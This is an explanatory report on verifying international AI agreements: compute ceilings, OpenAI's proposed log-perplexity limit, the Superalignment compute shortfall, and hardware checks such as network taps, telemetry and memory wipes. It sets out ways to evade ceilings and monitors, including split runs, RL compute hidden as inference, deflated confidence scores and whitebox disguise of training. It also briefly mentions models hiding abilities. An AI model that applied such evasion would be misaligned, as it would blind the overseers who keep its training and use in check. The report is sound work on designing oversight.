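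Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives enough detail about one model to apply the formula. Microsoft AI pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens. The model has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion per token, because it sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. The formula gives 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who counted all 1 trillion parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26, nearly 29 times as much, so an agreement has to state that N counts only the parameters used per token.

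*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Suppose an H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed with the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. A training run of 10^24 FLOP then takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 16 chips about 18 days.

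Scher and colleagues estimate that the smaller run would take 16 H100s only about a week, which implies roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip. An H100 can reach that speed with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The number of operations the same chips do in the same time can vary by a factor of two and a half, depending on the number format and how efficiently the engineers use the chips. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours therefore can't tell whether a run near the limit exceeded it.

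A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small by 2026 standards. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If one H100 does the work of about three A100s, as the article estimates, the run used the equivalent of at least 750,000 H100-days, more than 25 times the proposed ceiling.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They also wanted to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since it required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes other proposals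 that would reserve training above 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP for a joint international laboratory, and one that would ban training altogether above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How inspectors would count

The draft treaty covers all five parts of a quota. Before a monitored run starts, the responsible state must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. A technical body can ask for checkpoints during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Every 90 days, each state updates a register of its larger chip clusters, with their locations and serial numbers. A state that discovers a run over the limit must report and stop it, and can resume only with approval.

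Inspectors would have two independent ways to estimate a run's compute. From the code and data, they could calculate how many operations the run should need, using 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens). They could also calculate how many operations the chips could have done from the number of chips and the hours they were busy, which instruments in the data centre could record. For example, if 2,000 chips were busy for 40 days at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they could have done about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. If the developer declared a run of only 8 × 10^23 FLOP, either it used the chips very inefficiently or it used more than two-thirds of their time for something else.

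### Getting more from the same compute

A fixed compute ceiling weakens as training methods improve. In the conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer that stayed below 10^24 FLOP could train a model as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and at the top of that range the limit would be almost meaningless after a single year.

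The parties could lower the ceiling as methods improve. At a threefold improvement a year, it would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years to hold capability constant. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, though a change lasts only 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approves it. Every reduction also means monitoring smaller clusters, of which there are far more. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training.

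A developer could also divide one large run into several that each stay under the limit. It could train up to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, stop, and declare a new run that starts from the last checkpoint. Or it could train several versions of a model separately and then combine them. Microsoft AI did this for ordinary engineering reasons when it trained separate specialists for scientific reasoning, coding, and helpfulness and safety, then merged their abilities into a single model. If each specialist counted as its own run, the compute reported for the final model would be too low. An agreement can prevent this by counting all the compute that went into a model's ancestors, including any other model whose outputs it learned from.

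Splitting a run between sites is harder to stop. The draft treaty lets people keep groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one such group could do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Five groups could reach 10^24 if someone found a way to train a single model across all of them over the internet. The treaty forbids this, but nobody would be monitoring those chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or making the permitted clusters smaller. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent cheat might disguise them.

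The 6ND formula also undercounts reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts at a task before it learns from any of them. Generating one token takes about 2N operations. The draft treaty allows at most 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models, and a model with 35 billion active parameters would use all of that by generating about 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer could leave this compute out of the training total by recording it as ordinary inference.

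A limit on pretraining compute alone would miss most of this work. Transformer cites Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. Models can also solve harder problems when they run for longer, which does not add to the training compute. A compute ceiling is probably most useful for a year or two, or as a trigger for closer inspection, because inspectors can apply it before a run begins.

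### OpenAI's proposed ceiling on log-perplexity

A ceiling on a model's score would not have to be lowered each time someone found a better training method, because the score would reflect the improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a ceiling on 22 November 2026 in an essay that OpenAI published. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

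To measure log-perplexity, a tester gives the model a text one token at a time and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. Log-perplexity is the average error, so a perfect predictor would score 0. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the errors in natural logarithms would be 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity would be 1.07.

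The values below come from Pachocki's essay, except for the typical probabilities, which follow from the scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
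| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

The measure has practical advantages. A tester can calculate it quickly because the model doesn't have to write anything. Microsoft AI uses scores of this kind in its daily development work, partly because small changes in the format of a question can distort ordinary tests. It also trains a series of smaller models and fits a curve to their results:

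L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the error, C is the compute used for training, and A, α and E are numbers that engineers estimate from the smaller models. The error falls towards a floor, E, as compute rises. A developer could use such a curve to predict whether a planned run would cross an agreed limit. It could also measure the error throughout the run and stop before reaching the limit, which is much harder with a test of hacking or biology.

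However, nobody knows where the floor is for the text OpenAI uses. Pachocki expects gains in the score to shrink near the floor even as each one brings a larger jump in ability. A second limit just 0.03 below the first might therefore allow a much bigger advance than it seems to.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. He gave one example of a possible milestone, a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The proposal has a unit and a partly developed way to measure it, but no rule for what happens if a developer exceeds the limit.

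### What the score misses

Because OpenAI measures its scores on internal code, outsiders can't repeat the measurement or confirm that the company kept the sample out of training. Microsoft has access to the sample and can at least repeat the measurement, but it is a business partner of OpenAI rather than an independent inspector. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, announced a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

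Code is also only one kind of text, and Pachocki acknowledges that tests on code reveal little about GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned mainly from other material. A developer whose models learned mostly from scientific papers might score badly on OpenAI's code and still have a better model for chemistry. PYMNTS also reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

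Log-perplexity's most serious weakness is that it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than about 0.90, OpenAI could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement. Any capability ceiling based on log-perplexity therefore needs another limit, such as a cap on reinforcement learning or on scores in practical tests.

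### Comparing models that split text differently

Log-perplexity is an average per token, but developers use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text (a byte stores one English letter) and predict it equally well, with a total error of 200. The model whose tokeniser splits the text into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while the one whose tokeniser splits it into 200 has a log-perplexity of 1.00. This difference has nothing to do with ability, but it is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's model at 0.76.

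Dividing the total error by the number of bytes removes the discrepancy. Engineers usually express the result in bits, which means also dividing by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693:

bits per byte = (number of tokens × log-perplexity) ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

Both models then score 0.29. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) explains that dividing by the number of characters works equally well if every model reads the same text. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* keeps the familiar scale by adjusting every score to a common tokeniser's token count.

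Microsoft AI has already used bits per byte to compare its base model with models from Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. On one set of private code, DeepSeek's V4 Pro came first with the lowest score, 0.240. Microsoft AI's model scored 0.244 and Google's much smaller Gemma 4 scored 0.259. The code came from Microsoft AI's own training software, which might have favoured its model, but DeepSeek's model also came first on three sets of questions and problems that Microsoft AI bought from outside suppliers.

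Microsoft AI left out its multilingual tests because they drew on public material. It had kept that material out of its own training, but other developers might not have. It also had to leave out the leading closed models, because most developers' public interfaces don't let a tester calculate these scores. An inspector checking a ceiling would therefore need the weights or the developer's cooperation.

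### Cheating on a capability ceiling

Developers normally want a low error score because it makes their model look good, but a developer close to a ceiling would want a higher score. It could raise the score without weakening the model by making its predictions less confident. If the model spreads its probabilities more evenly but keeps the options in the same order, its average error rises while its first choice for each token stays the same. A tester can correct for this by adjusting the confidence until the error is as low as possible.

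A developer could also submit the wrong version of a model. Reinforcement learning and training for conversation often make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the finished product may have a higher prediction error than its base model. An agreement would have to require testing the base model and tie the result to a hash of its weights. Since developers often continue pretraining in several stages, the agreement would also need to require a new test after each substantial stage.

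Differences in training data are harder to handle. A developer could leave out the kind of text it expects in the test, then train on it after the inspectors have gone. Testers could briefly train each model on similar text before measuring it, as Taylor and colleagues did to recover abilities that models were hiding. This would better show what the model could soon do.

A neutral test could work as follows:

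1. An independent body pays many different writers and programmers for new text in several subjects and languages, keeps it secret and publishes a hash of the whole collection.
2. Each developer publishes hashes of its base models before the body chooses which part of the collection to use.
3. The model and the text meet on a machine that both sides have inspected. The developer can't read the text, and the testers can't copy the weights.
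4. The machine gives out only the bits per byte for each subject, with the margin of error.
5. The body then publishes that text so that others can check its quality, and never uses it again.

The collection would have to be large because good models score close together. If documents typically vary by 0.1 bits per byte around a model's average, a sample of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.001. That would be enough to distinguish Microsoft AI's model from DeepSeek's, whose scores on code differ by 0.004. Secret text would remove the need to trust a number that a developer calculated on its own code, though it wouldn't solve the problem of reasoning.

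### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A reserved share sets a minimum for one use of a resource. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

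Fortune reported the same month that the team had never come close to receiving 20%, citing about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly rejected requests for more chips. Their account fits what Leike said publicly. But OpenAI had never published figures for the team's share, so outsiders could not calculate the shortfall.

The promise covered only a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't explain how it would spread the compute over the four years. It could have meant giving the team a fifth of those chips from the first day, or delivering most of the promised compute in the fourth year. In the second case, the team could have received very little by May 2024 without OpenAI breaking its promise.

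Ordinary records would have settled most of this. An auditor would first need a list of OpenAI's chips and cloud contracts in July 2023, because "secured" probably includes capacity the company had ordered but not yet received. The software that assigns chips to jobs could then show how many chip-hours the team used each month, and bills from cloud providers would help confirm the company's total. The auditor would also want the team's requests for chips and OpenAI's replies, since low use could mean that OpenAI refused the requests or that the team had no experiments ready.

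If the July 2023 baseline were 50 million chip-hours a quarter and the team used 2 million, its share would be 4%, leaving it 8 million chip-hours short of the promised 20%. The auditor would have to convert different chips to a common unit, because otherwise a company could meet its promise with its oldest hardware. Access at busy times should count for more than hours that other teams could take back at short notice. OpenAI could have published a figure calculated this way each quarter without revealing anything about the research.

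An auditor would also need a list of the projects that qualify. Without one, a company could reach 20% by relabelling work it would have done anyway, such as training its chatbot to follow instructions. The 2023 promise named a particular team, which made it easier to check in this respect until OpenAI dissolved the team.

### Overproduction in OPEC

Oil producers have dealt with similar problems for decades. Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) agree on production limits for each member, but each can earn more by quietly exceeding its own. OPEC's monthly report therefore includes both the production figures that members' governments provide and estimates from independent firms. OPEC and its allies use the independent estimates to judge whether countries have kept to their limits. Since 2020 they have also asked countries that produced too much to compensate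 with deeper cuts in later months.

The lesson for AI is that the parties should agree, before a quota starts, on whose figures count and how a party will make up for an overrun. OPEC's rule doesn't guarantee compliance. Kazakhstan submitted a plan in 2024 to compensate for its overproduction, then exceeded its limit again in 2025. But independent figures made the excess public, and the other members could say how much Kazakhstan still had to make up.

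OpenAI could have used the same rule for its reserved share. A safety team that was 8 million chip-hours short in one quarter would receive those hours in the next, on top of its normal allocation. The team would need them quickly, because safety research is much less useful if it comes after the model it was meant for.

Compensating for a violation works less well with a ceiling than with a quota. A country that pumps too much oil this month can pump less next month, and the total supply comes out the same. A developer that trains a model above the limit still has the model, even if it accepts a lower limit next time. The developer could offer to delete the weights, but Barnett notes that it may be impossible to prove to other states that no copy remains. The draft treaty's rule that a run must stop as soon as it is discovered works only if inspectors discover the run before training is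 finished.

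## Technical evidence from chips and data centres

To stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, inspectors need evidence from the chips while they are running. They may also need it in places where they trust neither the operator's staff nor its records. Researchers usually design for the hardest case, in which a state wants to check a data centre run by a rival state. A company and its critics could use the same methods with fewer precautions.

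*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence and argues that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance on its own. Security features inside AI chips can record what the chips did, and inspectors can also tap the network cables or attach external sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which need little new technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are less confident about the first three, which they expect states could probably get round until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems.

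The same report separates declared computing from undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the operator described it truthfully and that it followed the rules. To rule out undeclared work, they have to establish that the known data centres did nothing else and that no unknown ones exist.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated types of agreement by how soon states could verify them. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, but would need five years of serious effort, perhaps less, before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. One plan in the report requires narrow-purpose verification hardware in every data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides have inspected, where they can run checks on secret data. The ratings are fairly cautious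 because they are based on the assumption that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

### One scheme from start to finish

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a complete scheme of this kind. The paper is a working draft on which Cankaya invites corrections, and nobody has built the whole system. It would use existing AI chips and mostly off-the-shelf parts, because new chips take years to design and make.

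Suppose a company keeps a withheld model on a cluster of a few hundred chips and has promised that its staff will use it only for safety testing. The company and the inspectors first agree on a boundary around the cluster. They make sure data can cross the boundary only through certain cables, and they guard and inspect the wiring.

Each cable carries data as pulses of light. A glass splitter sends a copy of the light to a device called a network tap, which calculates a hash of every small group of data packets without interpreting their contents. The hashes, short strings like the ones that identify a file of weights, go to both the inspector and the company. The company calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it can confirm that the tap sends out nothing else. Because the inspector already has the hashes, the company can't later replace the traffic with a more innocent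 version.

The company stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list in which it declares what each stretch of hashes represents. One stretch might be the model's answer to a particular request, and the next might be a file transfer.

Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and sends the choice over a one-way link to auditing computers in the company's own building. These computers have no other connection to the outside. The company has to give them the original traffic behind the chosen hashes, the model it declared and the settings it used.

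The auditing computers consist of at least three separate systems. The company trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party supplies the third. Each system checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded request and compares the output with the recorded answer. It then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the request broke the rules. The weights, prompts and code never leave the building, and a result can leave the room only if the systems agree on it. Normally the result shows only that the chosen hashes passed.

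The design needs three systems because neither side can be sure of the other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could hide a sabotaged circuit that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The only parts of this design that both sides have to trust are components such as glass splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

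Harack and colleagues propose sending the secret data to one shared data centre. Cankaya prefers an auditing room in each building, so that secret data never has to leave, even in encrypted form. But every room contains the inspector's equipment, which handles the company's weights, so more rooms mean more places where secrets could leak.

Network taps are probably the most mature part. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that the German stock exchange already uses similar devices to record trading traffic, and that ordinary programmable chips can calculate hashes at the speed of the fastest links. A stock exchange doesn't expect a foreign state to attack its taps, but a tap used for verification might face such an attack. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore designed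 a tap whose processors check one another's hashes.

Training is harder to cover than inference. The chips in a training run exchange so much data that the boundary might have to enclose the entire cluster. Otherwise, inspectors would have to tap the cluster's much faster internal links, perhaps by sampling them at random.

### How large a sample is enough

Recomputing everything would take a second data centre as large as the first. Suppose the auditors instead divide the record into segments, such as single requests to the model, and check each segment with probability f. If m segments break the rules, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − f)^m. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

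1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 1% and m = 300, this is about 95%. The figure is the same for the inspector who examined 300 jobs, but here 300 is the number of violations.

Random sampling is most likely to catch a violation that involves many calls to the model. An AI agent that works on forbidden research overnight might call the model a thousand times, and a 1% sample would almost certainly include at least one of those calls. Someone who asked the model only ten forbidden questions would have about a 90% chance of escaping detection.

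The formula works only if the record is complete, as the inspector's list of jobs must be. A segment that left the cluster without passing a tap would be missing from the record. The segments to check must also be chosen at random, and the operator must not learn which ones were chosen until the hashes are fixed.

The formula also assumes that auditors choose segments one by one. If they instead sampled 1% of whole hours, and all 300 forbidden requests fell within three hours, the chance of catching any would drop from 95% to about 3%. Finally, it assumes that auditors recognise every violation they sample. If they recognised only half of the forbidden requests, a 1% sample of segments would have a 78% chance of catching at least one.

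If the auditing computers work at the same speed as the ones they check, checking 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips takes about 1,000 chips. Checking a fixed number of segments takes much less computing. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of segments broke the rules, whether the site handled a million requests or a billion. But 0.1% of a billion requests could still be a million violations, which is plenty for a research team.

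Cankaya's own example has the same weakness. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a computation was correct without revealing the data. These proofs could one day replace the auditing room, but they are slow. One chip takes about 13 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. In the example, an operator has 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day, and uses 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs. A day without a failure shows with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. This takes only 0.05% of the chips, but it would still allow nearly five million forbidden requests a day. For a model 100 times as large, each proof would take about ten times as much computation.

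For a withheld model, it therefore makes sense to put a tight boundary around a small cluster and check a large share of its work. A small sample of a whole company's computing can show that nearly all of it serves the declared purpose.

### When a recomputation does not match

If the operator can't supply data that match a hash, it fails the check. A recomputation that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the model or the settings, or the software may have a fault.

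Even an honest operator has to take care to get matching results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which sometimes changes a word in a language model's output. The order depends on the type of chip, the software version, how the operator divided the model between chips and how many requests it processed together. During inference, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log that one extra number at each step. Cankaya used this information to exactly reproduce the outputs of Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

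A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component would prevent a match. The commenter later accepted that this was less of a problem for inference than they had thought, but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Until methods for checking training are ready, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models. The lack of those methods matters less for verifying a training pause, because inspectors can check that the chips were busy with inference instead.

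False alarms could do more damage than missed violations. Suppose the auditing computers check a million segments a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000. Inspectors would receive 100 false alarms a day and might stop taking alarms seriously. The problem gets worse when an AI system has to judge what a request was for, because that requires interpretation rather than arithmetic.

Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual rate of false alarms before they rely on the system. They would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that must end in a finding of either technical error or cheating. The draft leaves the procedure open, and the same commenter considered this the draft's least developed part. Inside a company, an embedded evaluator could look at the original data and ask an engineer what happened. If the parties were rival states, the operator would see such an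 inquiry as the kind of exposure that the hashes were supposed to prevent.

### Other ways to observe the chips

Taps and recomputation give detailed evidence but require a lot of equipment. Other methods establish less, but they could supplement taps and recomputation, or be enough on their own when the claim is simple.

| Method | What it measures | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
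| **Chip security features** | Which code and model a chip loaded | Only the agreed facts, if the chip is secure | On sale, but too weak against a state |
| **Power and activity readings** | Whether chips are training or doing something else | How busy the chips are, but no weights or data | Tested on servers with up to eight chips |
| **Limits on links** | How fast data moves between servers | Data rates | Simple versions could be ready within a year |
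| **Memory wipes** | Whether a machine still stores anything undeclared | How much memory it has | Early laboratory tests |
| **Chip counts** | How many chips are at a site | The site's size and layout | Needs access more than new technology |

### Security features built into chips

A chip that can sign a statement about the model it is running could also keep a log of its work for later inspection. Baker and colleagues think that features like these could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, since they measure the computation where it happens. The operator would only have to reveal what the parties had agreed on.

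The obstacle is that verifiers have to trust the chip and the company that made it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that researchers have reverse-engineered Nvidia's confidential computing and broken it in practice at low cost. Nvidia doesn't claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks, which an operator with its own data centre is best placed to carry out. If existing chips can't be made secure enough, states might have to replace them.

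*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a sturdier version, which adds a second processor to enforce the rules and seals it with the AI chip in a protective enclosure. It could, for example, count the operations in a job that runs across many chips, which would let inspectors check a compute ceiling directly. The parties could also update the rules after installation. But the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip, so they would arrive too late for an agreement that had to start within months.

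### Telling training from inference

Training a model on a token takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it, and the additional work affects how much power a chip draws and how it uses memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether this difference is enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements from Nvidia chips every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Ordinary chips already provide these measurements, and collecting them doesn't slow the work down. The measurements contain no weights or training data.

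Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, in machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight data-centre chips. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their program correctly told training from everything else 98.2% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they trained the program on runs from some kinds of data-centre chip and tested it on others, but a program trained on runs from consumer chips often did worse than guessing on data-centre ones.

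Despite its 98.2% rate, the program would raise false alarms in use. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training, so if a data centre ran 1,000 honest inference jobs, inspectors would have to look into about 30 of them. They could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but would then miss more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the program in response. They developed 20 families of disguise and tested each on a version of the program that had never encountered it. The program still detected 92% of the disguised runs on average. But the rate fell to 43% for one light form of training when the person hiding it knew exactly how the program worked. They called this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the program from the regulator.

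*Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a critique of the paper, argues that this scenario would be normal between rival states, because neither would accept a monitoring program it couldn't inspect. The critique is right about states, so 43% is the more relevant figure for a treaty. The higher figures apply better to a cloud provider monitoring its customers, because it can keep its program secret.

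All these results also depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud customer normally can't alter the readings, but the chips' owner might, so the chips would need protection against tampering. Inspectors could compare a chip's power figures with those from a separate meter, as Rahman and Tajdari did for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. Baker and colleagues propose using such meters to estimate a site's total computing. If the declared jobs account for only 80% of it, inspectors can ask about the rest without knowing anything about the jobs.

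### Limits on links between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large sets of corrections to its weights, whereas a model answering customers mostly sends and receives text. An agreement could therefore limit the bandwidth between racks, so that a site remains suitable for inference but is bad for training. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Operators could replace them with cables that carry 100 megabytes a second, or install simple devices that limit each rack to about 100 kilobytes a second.

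Sending text takes very little network capacity. In late 2025 Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month on the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100 chips. For a rack with the computing power of 100 H100s, that is about 6,000 tokens a second, or a little over 20 kilobytes of text a second. Sending 10 gigabytes of corrections takes a fraction of a second at today's network speeds but would take about 28 hours at 100 kilobytes a second.

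This would suit a company that claimed to have stopped training while it continued to serve customers, as OpenAI did in September. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and data rates, which reveal almost nothing about the model. The company would have to do any permitted training elsewhere.

The limits would slow pretraining much more than reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. The essay therefore concludes that existing prototypes would probably not slow AI development much on their own. It estimates that any one of three stronger measures would make training with current methods impractical:

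- accounting for more than 95% of a site's computing
- wiping its memory every few minutes
- recomputing outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry anything undeclared

Current recomputation prototypes allow about 1%, which is 100 times too much. In a later note, the essay's author was more hopeful and expected teams to build prototypes of some of these measures within months, but warned that better training methods, especially ones that AI systems discover, could make limits on links much less effective.

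### Memory wipes

A hidden model or an unfinished training run has to be stored somewhere. A memory wipe removes it by filling the machine with data that the inspector can check. The inspector sends a short random number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough values to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations and allows only about a thousandth of a second for each reply. The machine can answer in time only if it has stored the values, which leaves no room for anything else. The operator reveals nothing except how much memory the machine has.

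*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports some of the first measurements. The firm started with a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, and filled more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk. It then tested H200 chips, which Nvidia makes for data centres.

At first the calculation was far too slow, because the method has to discard the many values that would be easy to recalculate on demand. To fill 130 gibibytes securely, Amodo would have had to calculate more than 2,000 times as many values as it kept, which would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made the calculation much faster. Amodo now estimates that wiping one tray of GB200 chips, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes.

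Slow disks remain a problem. Amodo's disk was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but it averaged about 160 mebibytes a second over a full terabyte. At that speed, writing to all 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Amodo also published a correction to its original results, because its first calculation had left out part of the security requirement. The correction is useful because an agreement based on the earlier times would have relied on the method to do more than it could.

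A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of a tray's working time, which a company might accept. But that is about ten times too slow for wiping every few minutes, even without the disks. The machine also has to keep a small operating system running during the wipe, which leaves some memory unwiped. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than one gibibyte but hasn't yet minimised the space the chip's own software takes up. The essay on slowing training calculates that a wipe would have to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to rule out a hidden model of one gigabyte. Amodo is looking into whether data centres could keep their disks apart from the chips.

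### Counting chips on site

Counting chips is the simplest technical check and the easiest to explain to the public. The operator gives inspectors a list of its chips with their serial numbers and positions. Inspectors choose positions at random, open the machines and compare the serial numbers with the list. If 2% of the listed chips were missing, checking 150 positions would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

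Under the New START arms control treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. AI companies could likewise cover the cooling systems and cabling they consider secret while inspectors count the chips. A count can confirm that the listed chips are where the operator says they are, which matters if the operator might have moved some to a site without taps. Inspectors can't use a count to determine what the chips computed or to find chips that were never listed.

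Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states that don't trust each other's monitoring could disconnect their AI chips from the power supply and let rivals confirm it. An inspector would not need to understand the chips or their software. But the operator would lose all income from those chips, so this could only work for a short pause or for chips that weren't needed to serve customers.

### The pilots of 2026

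Most of these methods have worked only in separate experiments, and two small companies are trying to combine them. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that checks whether a recomputed answer is close enough to the original even when the two aren't identical. Amodo has separate projects on hashing traffic, analysing power use and designing taps.

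Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test of equipment for monitoring AI chips. Lucid, a startup, is adding the equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that will use them for its normal work. The equipment is supposed to confirm where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared jobs and which model they have loaded. The institute will then attack the system without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results, including failures, will be public.

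This test is more valuable than a demonstration because an outside team attacks the system with its own plan and is more likely to try something the builders never considered. Rahman and Tajdari designed the disguises that their own program had to detect, and Amodo found the error in its own wipe calculation only after publication.

Lucid, though, aims only to estimate a server's computing from its power use to within 10%. Even if it succeeds, power readings alone could not show that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a site's computing, the level described as necessary in the essay on slowing training. Lucid also says that nobody knows how to scale its design from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and calls the design "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Lucid Computing's *AI infra field guide* describes another of its test sites, where researchers can study power and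 cabling in a single cabinet. That site has no fast links for training, and Lucid could not guarantee that it would have AI chips.

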